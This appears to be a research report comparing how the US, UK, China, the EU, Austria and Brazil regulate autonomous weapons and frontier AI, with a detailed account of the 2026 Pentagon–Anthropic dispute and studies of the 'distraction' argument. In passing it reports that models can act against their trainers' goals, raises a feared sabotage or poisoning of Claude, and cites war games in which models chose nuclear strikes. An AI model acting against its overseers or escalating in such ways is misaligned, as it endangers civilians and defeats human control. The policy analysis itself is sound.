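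Critics in Washington relied mostly on other arguments. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. He also warned that an accident might lead other countries to restrict American use of their bases or airspace. That would give an adversary a reason to cause an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. He doubted that officials could analyse such risks properly in 90 days.

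### What Congress proposed

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that combines the two camps' demands more closely than either American policy document does. Liang reports that the bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify what this requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to keep records of the targets it selected and the logic it used, which could help investigators after a wrongful strike.

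The senators also wanted a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help both camps, because the same sensor fault might kill a family in one place and destroy a foreign army's radar in another. They also wanted to ban the use of AI or autonomous systems for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

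The senators still supported autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and recommending a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Liang was unsure how the Senate text would fare in Congress. Even so, a committee with a Republican majority accepted detailed rules that came largely from a Democratic bill. It was willing to bind American forces by domestic law while American diplomats were resisting an international treaty.

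Liang attributes the wave of bills partly to unease about the administration's changes. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring suppliers to let the Pentagon put their models to "any lawful use". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic followed soon after.

### Britain's two institutions

The British Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy in June 2022 with a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The statement promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It also committed the ministry to reducing bias and harm, and to keeping people responsible. In November 2024 the ministry turned these principles into instructions, known as JSP 936. They bind ministry staff but give injured civilians no new law to rely on.

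*Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee's December 2023 report on AI in weapons, urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and ensure human control at every stage of their life. It also urged Britain to lead an international effort to prohibit AI in nuclear command. The report dealt with both civilian harm and catastrophe, a month after the Bletchley Park summit had concentrated on frontier models.

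The government had founded the AI Safety Institute around the time of that summit to test advanced models. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change put security ahead of one kind of present harm, but it is not evidence that humanitarian law lost priority, because the institute had never been responsible for the law of war.

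The renamed institute kept working on loss of control, and ministers said it would cooperate with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of frontier AI. This linked the two policies institutionally but did not give them a common rule. The institute cannot order a company to hold back a dangerous model, and it does not decide which weapons the army may use.

Britain has been cautious about binding rules in both fields. In 2023 it joined the United States, Australia, Canada and Japan in a proposal that would treat autonomous weapons as lawful if states took effective measures to comply with humanitarian law. It was also ahead of other governments in testing frontier models, but relied on companies' cooperation. A preference for flexible rules explains both choices, so they don't show that either subject displaced the other.

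### China's five conditions

China submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW in December 2021. It asked states, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and warned of miscalculation, escalation and damage to strategic stability. It also called for new weapons to comply with humanitarian law and remain under human control.

A Chinese working paper of 2022 divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave unacceptable weapons five characteristics:

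- they are lethal;
- no person intervenes or exercises control while they carry out a task;
- nobody can terminate them once they have started;
- they kill indiscriminately;
- they learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

China's definition combines the humanitarian camp's objection to indiscriminate killing with the other camp's fear of losing control of a weapon that cannot be terminated or that learns in unexpected ways. Combining these concerns made the definition much narrower, because on the usual reading a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets all five conditions. The drone that hunts for trucks would fall outside the definition because its software does not learn after launch, even if it had no radio link and could not tell soldiers from families. A text that required only one of the last three conditions would prohibit far more.

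China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which is mainly about AI in general, asked states to keep AI under human control and major countries to be prudent about military uses. A Chinese standards committee went further in September 2025 with the second version of its AI safety framework, which discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Like the military papers, both documents are non-binding. China has binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public, but they deal largely with content, data and security.

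Chinese officials thus mention extreme risk more openly than Trump's memorandum does, and they have said more in favour of rules on autonomous weapons. But they have supported prohibiting only lethal weapons that an army can neither direct nor stop, which few armies would want.

### The European Union's military exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places the strictest binding duties in this comparison on companies that build advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can fine a company that breaches these duties up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

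The preamble to the EU AI Act lists dangers often raised in warnings about human extinction, including chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves and problems of control. But Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an army could use a truck-hunting drone without any of the tests the Act requires for software that screens job applicants.

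Lawmakers explained the exemption in the preamble, where they wrote that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This left the subject to a body of law that governments in Geneva have been unable to extend. The humanitarian camp can fairly complain about the resulting gap, but it comes from the division of powers within the EU, not from a belief that military AI is harmless or a choice to work on extinction risk instead.

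The exemption's wording also leaves a connection between the two fields, because it applies to AI systems, while the duties on systemic risk apply to the underlying models. A company that sells a model to civilian customers keeps those duties when an army also buys it. If testers find that the model invents details when its sources conflict, the company may correct the fault for both a hospital and the army. However, the Act does not require the army to test the targeting program it builds on the model.

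The EU's main binding rule on weapons is a funding restriction in the 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research. The regulation bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people, except for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. A member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money.

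### Austria and Brazil

Austria is one of the most persistent supporters of a weapons treaty. Its 2023 paper to the CCW, which Klare quotes, frames the issue in purely humanitarian terms. It proposes prohibiting weapons that are not under effective human control at all times and that choose people as targets in a way that violates "the dignity and worth of the human person".

Austria campaigns for binding rules on weapons and is also subject to the strictest duties on advanced models, because the AI Act applies directly there. The Act is only partial evidence of Austria's own priorities, since Austria negotiated it with the other EU members. But accepting the Act did not lead Austria to soften its position on weapons.

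Brazil has followed a similar course with fewer laws in place. In February 2023 it joined other Latin American and Caribbean states in the Belén Communiqué, which called for a binding treaty. In December 2024 its Senate passed a general AI bill partly modelled on the EU's approach. The bill would impose extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI with systemic risk, although the senators defined that risk mainly by its effect on fundamental rights.

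The Brazilian bill also prohibits AI in autonomous weapon systems, which the EU's Act does not. But the bill exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence. Together, the two provisions would restrict police forces and private security companies but probably not the army. That would meet one of Stop Killer Robots' demands, protection from autonomous weapons outside war, and leave the group's other demands to a treaty.

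### The documents side by side

In each cell, the entry before the semicolon concerns weapons or military AI, and the entry after it advanced or general-purpose AI. All the states start from a common principle on responsibility for weapons. As Blanchard and Goussac recount, the GGE agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

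| Documents | Harms named | Who must keep control | What is binding | Who answers for failure | Does either refer to the other subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States:** Directive 3000.09 (2023 version); NSPM-11 (2026) | Unintended attacks; suppliers cutting off AI, unlawful surveillance | Commanders and operators; the government | Orders to the Pentagon; orders to agencies | Defence personnel; commanders and agency heads | Yes. NSPM-11 orders a new directive |
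| **United Kingdom:** policy statement (2022) and JSP 936 (2024); AI Security Institute's remit (2025) | Bias, unlawful or unreliable systems; biological weapons, cyberattacks, crime | People, as the context requires; not specified | Instructions to defence staff; nothing for companies | People in the chain of command; not specified | Yes. The institute works with the defence laboratory |
| **China:** papers on military AI (2021) and weapons (2022); global initiative (2023) and safety framework (2025) | Escalation, indiscriminate killing; loss of control, misuse | People; people | Nothing; nothing | People, under the 2019 principle; developers, providers and users | Yes. The initiative asks for prudence in military uses |
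| **European Union:** Defence Fund regulation (2021); AI Act (2024) | Attacks on people without human control; mass-casualty weapons, loss of control | People who select and attack targets; model developers | A condition on grants; duties with fines | Not specified; model developers | Yes. The Act exempts military systems |
| **Austria:** paper to the CCW (2023); the EU's AI Act | Violations of human dignity; the same as for the EU | People, at all times; model developers | Nothing yet; duties with fines | People, under the 2019 principle; model developers | Yes. The Act exempts military systems |
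| **Brazil:** Belén Communiqué (2023); Senate bill (2024) | Humanitarian and social harm; harm to fundamental rights | People; developers and users | Nothing; nothing unless the bill becomes law | People, under the 2019 principle; developers, suppliers and users | Yes. The bill bans autonomous weapons but exempts national defence |

Each government knew about the subject it was leaving out or assigning elsewhere, but they had different reasons for mentioning it. Trump connected frontier models and weapons in order to speed up the use of both, while the EU's lawmakers mentioned military AI to exclude it.

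The weapons documents assign responsibility to people who use force, while the documents on advanced AI that assign companies any responsibility assign it mostly to developers. When a targeting program is built on a commercial model, the commander may answer for the strike and the developer for the model's general safety, but nobody clearly answers for the decision to build the model into the targeting program. CSIS argues that the software that merges sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Stop Killer Robots reached a similar conclusion when it extended its mandate to targeting software, although CSIS also wants to help the armed forces adopt such software.

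### Do stricter frontier rules mean weaker weapons rules?

The comparison gives little evidence of a trade-off between the camps. The EU has the strongest duties on extreme risk, and many of its members support binding weapons rules. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the states that proposed a treaty negotiation in November 2026. France and Germany joined the 2025 statement that the draft was ready for negotiations. The United States opposed a treaty and did not address runaway AI in its June memorandum.

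In 2018, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States and Russia already belonged to a small minority that opposed any new measures on autonomous weapons. The extinction statement and the first government institutes for testing frontier models came five years later. Concern about extinction therefore cannot have caused the two governments' opposition, which they held before they took up the subject.

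American policy since then also does not show one concern replacing the other. Biden issued an executive order on the risks of advanced AI in October 2023, and his diplomats voted for the UN's weapons resolution the following year. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his diplomats voted against the resolution that December. If attention to extreme risk had been weakening support for humanitarian rules, that support should have grown after the order was revoked.

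Strategic rivalry explains the American documents better. Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and complained that competitors used AI with little regard for human oversight. A government that thinks this way may believe that any international limit on drones or frontier models would help its rivals.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analyse such language more systematically. Securitisation means persuading an audience that something threatens the survival of a country or another valued thing, so that exceptional measures seem justified. They examined 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and distinguished two ways of talking about security. Threat language identifies an adversary and demands urgent action, while risk language focuses on causes of future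 harm and favours precautions. Biden's 2023 order mainly used risk language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that competition between states can undermine the cooperation that a danger to all humanity would require.

They also labelled passages by subject and counted how often the labels occurred together. "Control" occurred with "catastrophic" 41 times. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". In these texts, people discussed military AI mainly as a contest with an enemy, and discussed catastrophe in other passages. The sample is small and predates Trump's second term, and the researchers chose texts that explicitly discussed AI's dangers. But the pattern suggests that military AI has a separate vocabulary because of rivalry, not necessarily because talk of extinction has displaced humanitarian concerns.

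Rivalry is only part of the explanation, because two rivals can both gain from a limit that binds them equally, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to limit nuclear missiles. The Senate committee was even willing to adopt rules that would bind only American forces, which it would have rejected if it had simply feared falling behind. Its members may have accepted such rules because the United States could interpret and amend its own law, whereas a treaty would give other governments a say.

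Another possible explanation is that governments are readier to regulate what they do not make. Austria gives up few weapons by supporting a treaty, and most of the companies that build the largest models are outside the EU. France fits this explanation less well. It has nuclear weapons, a large arms industry and the AI developer Mistral, but it still supported negotiations on autonomous weapons and accepted the AI Act, though it opposed the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

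Six cases, two of which share the same AI law, are not enough to distinguish rivalry from cost or a general dislike of international rules. They can still count against crowding out, because that theory predicts a conflict between the two kinds of rules, and the documents show none. Staffing records might reveal smaller losses, for example if the British government had moved experts from weapons policy to frontier AI.

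### From documents to practice

The Pentagon has set a detailed timetable for its autonomous weapons plans. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to nominate its first permanent commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by October. The officials wrote that the defense secretary can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

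The officials want cheap, plentiful machines that win "the cost exchange", meaning that the fighting should cost the enemy more than it costs their own side. In its post to effective altruists, FLI had feared autonomous weapons because they would make killing cheap. An army that expects to fight a larger one benefits from the low price that campaigners in both camps consider dangerous.

These deadlines are also only plans, and a government can miss them as easily as it can neglect a safety rule. Budgets are better evidence of what a government is prepared to do. The Senate committee wanted the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against a realistic enemy. According to Liang, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in the same year's budget request.

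## The 2026 dispute over military use of Anthropic's models

The Pentagon's plans for AI depend partly on the terms companies set for selling it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was founded out of concern about extreme risks from advanced AI, which places its origins in the catastrophic risk camp. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The limit on weapons was much like one that the humanitarian law camp had sought since 2012. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to Anthropic's refusal by trying to shut the company out of government work.

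### From contract to blacklist

The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a forbidden use by technical means.

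That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging draft wording with Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and pointed out that Hegseth was threatening both to label the company a danger and to treat its product as essential.

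The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism" and of wanting "veto power" over military operations. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract.

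DW quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The public disagreement was therefore about who should set the limits. American diplomats had argued in Geneva that existing law was enough for autonomous weapons, and the contract wording "all lawful uses" rests on the same argument.

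*Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) said that private companies should not take part in operational decisions and that the two limits concerned broad kinds of use. Michael remembered a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception. If he remembered correctly, the complaint about a veto had some basis, but only for the two forbidden uses. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a wider role.

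### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic explained the two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and in the emails and declarations that Lin quoted. Its reasons for the two were quite different.

| Possible reason | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable models | The main reason: Claude cannot yet do this reliably, and a mistake could be grave | Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended |
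| Civilian harm | The weapons would put civilians and American troops at risk | Not given |
| Law | Not given, though Amodei said proper guardrails do not exist | The law is out of date: agencies can buy records of people's movements without a warrant |
| Democratic rights | A January essay by Amodei asked for firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism" | The main reason: it threatens fundamental liberties |
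| Loss of control | Not given | Not given |

Anthropic objects to surveillance on principle, and better software would strengthen that objection. Its objection to autonomous weapons could end if the weapons became reliable enough. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. A humanitarian campaigner who thinks no machine should decide to kill a person could therefore support Anthropic's limit in 2026 and oppose the company a few years later.

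Amodei came closest to the humanitarian camp when he wrote that, without proper oversight, these weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgement of trained troops. But his statement did not mention humanitarian law or the dignity of the people attacked.

More surprisingly, Anthropic, a safety company, did not cite loss of control as a reason for its refusal. The audience may partly explain this, since a company trying to keep a military customer has reason to talk about reliability instead of runaway machines. Reliability and loss of control also overlap. Lin recorded as undisputed that models like Claude can act against the goals of the people who trained them, and that this risk grows when they work with little supervision. A humanitarian lawyer would call the same defect unpredictability. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose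 for which our company was founded", which suggests its founding concern influenced the refusal even though its public arguments were about other things.

Anthropic was less firm about one of its commitments on extreme risk. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) recounts that the company had once pledged to stop training new models unless it could guarantee safety guidelines in advance. Anthropic published a looser version of that policy on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth. The shared date is poor evidence that its stand on weapons and surveillance crowded out its commitment on catastrophic risk, because a company takes longer than a day to rewrite such a policy and Anthropic had commercial reasons to loosen it anyway.

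### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. On 27 August Lin struck down one of them. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

Much of her reasoning concerned a fear that Anthropic might sabotage its own product. Michael had written that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then argued that the company might poison a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

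The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations. At the hearing in May, the two judges in the majority had treated AI's unpredictability as a point in the Pentagon's favour. One of them, Neomi Rao, said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

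Both camps have long cited unpredictability as a reason to keep AI out of weapons. In this dispute, the same concern helped a defence secretary reject a supplier for setting limits on weapons. The majority also saw an unexpected shutdown as the danger, whereas the catastrophic risk camp wants people to be able to shut down a dangerous system.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Until it does, only one of the two designations stands.

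Both courts based their rulings on free speech, fair procedure and government purchasing law, and neither decided whether an autonomous weapon would be lawful. The result still matters to both camps, because a developer that withheld a model from the armed forces for fear of losing control of it might face the same designation as one that objected to autonomous weapons.

### Who came to Anthropic's side

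Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) appeared on 3 March, four days after Trump's order, while delegates were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. Human Rights Watch cited the dispute as evidence that the Pentagon was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards, and urged governments to strengthen the draft rules. It supported the same limit as Anthropic without acting as the company's ally, arguing from its own long-standing objections about distinction and accountability rather than from Anthropic's reasons. It also warned that biased algorithms could hurt women, people of colour and people with disabilities more than others.

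Many others took Anthropic's side in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and free speech groups. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed one together (*Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). Catholic scholars filed the *Brief of Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists as Amici Curiae* (2026). The American Federation of Teachers, which endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, joined a brief with investors. The docket lists one brief supporting the Pentagon, from a fellow of the America First Policy Institute.

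Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic. This is the clearest case of technology workers acting together across companies, and some of them were opposing their employer's customer. OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement and, according to Human Rights Watch, agreed to allow "any lawful use".

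None of the two camps' best-known organisations, including FLI, the Center for AI Safety, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots, filed or signed a brief in the same case, although it was an obvious occasion for the camps to sign one document. Organisations can help in other ways, and a procurement lawsuit may have seemed a poor use of their lawyers. The broad coalition that did form was defending a company's right to refuse the government, which people can support without caring about either civilians in war or human extinction.

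In *Anthropic's line in the sand*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business praised Anthropic for insisting on a debate, though not for settling one.

### Targeting with a person still involved

Other human rights groups argued that Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons overlooked the danger from systems that leave a person formally in charge. Four of them told Lin this in March, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026). Five groups, including Access Now, developed the argument in June in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), which supported neither party.

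The truck that carried a family away from the fighting illustrates their point. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden Claude to fly the drone and choose the truck itself. The terms would have allowed Claude to pick the truck out of satellite images if an officer then approved the strike after a glance, even though the family would have died in both cases.

The groups were mainly concerned with Maven, an American targeting system that relied on Claude at the time. They wrote that such systems cut the time between finding a target and killing it from days or weeks to seconds, which is too short for the checks that the law of war requires. Doing those checks properly would use up much of the time saved.

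If software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, an officer who spends 20 seconds on each can approve them all in under six hours. If checking for civilians and judging proportionality takes 30 minutes per target, the list takes 500 hours, or 63 officers working eight-hour shifts. The groups went too far in concluding that armies can gain speed only by breaking the law, because an army could employ the 63 officers and use the software to save time searching images. But Anthropic's terms did not require the Pentagon to do so.

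Iran and Gaza supplied the evidence for this criticism, and the claims about them are not equally well founded.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran | The US military's own statement, reported by Fox News, which added that people make the final decisions | Confirmed |
| They used Claude | A senior US official's acknowledgement, cited in Anthropic's court filing | Confirmed, but not for any particular strike |
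| Outdated targeting data led American forces to bomb a girls' school in Iran | Press reports about an initial Pentagon review | Reported |
| Claude contributed to the school bombing | The known use of Claude in the war | Not established |
| Israeli forces used software to suggest targets in Gaza | The Israeli military's own descriptions | Confirmed |
| Israeli officers approved people listed by a program called Lavender after about 20 seconds each | Anonymous intelligence officers interviewed by +972 Magazine in 2024 | Alleged; the military denied using AI to identify militants |

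The last two rows concern Israeli software, not Claude. In the school bombing, old data could have reached the attackers through Claude, another program or a person with a list. The Tech Justice Law Project and its partners used the bombing to illustrate how a model may accurately summarise bad data without any warning that the data is bad. They also accused the Pentagon of using Anthropic's technology to violate international law, though no court has found that it did.

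People used the war in Iran to support opposite conclusions. The human rights groups took it as proof that a person's approval does not protect civilians. Anthropic cited the official's acknowledgement in its lawsuit, where Claude's continued use in combat made it harder to believe that the Pentagon feared sabotage. Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude so that troops would not lose it during "major combat operations". The appeals court also considered the war when it refused in April to suspend the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interference in a wartime purchase.

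FLI's commentary on the New York forum in September had used strikes on schools to lead into warnings of more extreme dangers. The human rights groups borrowed from the catastrophic risk camp. They cited a study in which leading models, including one of Anthropic's, chose nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of simulated war games, and they used António Guterres's line about humanity's fate as an epigraph. Their use of the study is good evidence that groups defending civilians now see the risk of nuclear escalation as part of their own case, although a war game is weak evidence of what officers would do with a model's advice.

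### One refusal among several companies

The dispute illustrates how one camp can help the other without an agreement between them. Anthropic refused, the government punished it, journalists covered the dispute, and within days Human Rights Watch had a new example to put before diplomats. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) then set out the issues for American legislators. In June a Senate committee backed detailed rules on human judgement in weapons.

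The later steps are less certain than the first. Human Rights Watch would have lobbied the Geneva meeting in any case, and the senators had other reasons to worry about the Pentagon's plans. American and Russian diplomats still weakened the text in Geneva six months later, despite the publicity.

This one case also can't show how often such help occurs. Reporters noticed it because it ended in a public fight with a president, and they would probably have missed a company that quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms or quietly declined to bid. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to list every AI company that negotiated with a military, find out what each one refused and why, and check whether humanitarian campaigners gained anything from it. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers and that none had ever raised its concerns, which gives a rough idea of what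 such a list might look like.

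## Studies of researchers and of public opinion

Researchers have used surveys, news articles and academic papers to look for patterns beyond single cases such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They often want to find out whether fear of catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already causes. Most of their studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, or existential risk with present harm. AI safety researchers work on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, and some study the risk of human extinction. AI ethics researchers work on problems such as bias, privacy and unfair automated decisions.

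Studies of AI ethics researchers give only indirect evidence about humanitarian law advocates. The advocates are mostly lawyers, campaigners and diplomats who try to change what armies do, while the researchers mostly study civilian software and publish at computing conferences.

### The distraction argument

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harm predates the dispute over the open letters of 2023. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from pressing issues. One said such stories were easy to tell but did not necessarily describe the greatest risk. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made the complaint more bluntly: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

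Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noticed that critics had made this case mostly in the media and seldom in academic work. They reconstructed it as a formal argument whose conclusion follows if two premises are true. The first is that talk about existential risk has the four effects in the table. The second is that if it does, it distracts people from dealing with the real harm AI causes today.

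| Claimed effect | What it concerns | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More hype about AI and more investment in it | Companies' money | ChatGPT explains the boom more simply |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Companies' influence over policy | Executives have long done this in other industries, usually by playing risks down |
| AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks | Public attention | Companies also respond to present failures, as Google did when its Gemini model made historically inaccurate images |
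| Politicians aim their bills at future AI | Policy | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk about existential risk causes it, and whether it would divert effort from addressing present harm. Their best point is that ChatGPT could have caused both the spread of extinction warnings and the simultaneous growth of investment in generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion.

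Their evidence on policy is thinner. One governor's choices are weak evidence about other governments, and California's legislators had already spent time on the bill he vetoed, which is the kind of loss the critics complain about. The formal version also requires more than the critics need, because talk about extinction would be a distraction if it led politicians to neglect present harm, whatever happened to investment.

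On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention is not always zero-sum and that rules against present harm may also make extinction less likely. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased text from training data, for example, may do little to prevent a catastrophe. They therefore call the argument largely unsupported rather than refuted. Uuk works for FLI, so the group was not neutral, but readers can check its reasoning.

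One critic they cite, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, wanted people to concentrate on known problems with AI, such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. Although she worked for a humanitarian organisation, her examples belong to AI ethics, and she did not say that concern about extinction was distracting anyone from the laws of war.

Other critics think "present harm" is itself too narrow a focus. A House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither focus adequately describes the harm AI may do in poorer countries. It quotes an earlier accusation that wealthy parties who talk about existential risk are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual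 suffering".

### What people think after reading about extinction

The part of the distraction argument about public attention is the easiest to test by experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

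Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

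The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on these ratings.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

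A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest do not change. This change is modest, but it came from only five headlines.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, both results from Study 1 and the rise of 0.25 in Study 3 were still significant. The other results were not, although the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 only just missed the usual threshold.

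That fall is the only sign of displacement in the table. It may not mean that people cared less about immediate harm, since someone who has just read about the end of humanity may rate the impact of job losses lower by comparison. In Study 3, which had more participants, the effect was a rise of 0.11. The published figures imply a margin of error from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely, but a small one is possible. The methods also differed slightly, in that participants in Study 3 rated every statement about immediate harm, while those in Study 2 rated one chosen at random.

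Participants in every group in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. Bias, misinformation and job losses remained among their main worries even after they read about extinction.

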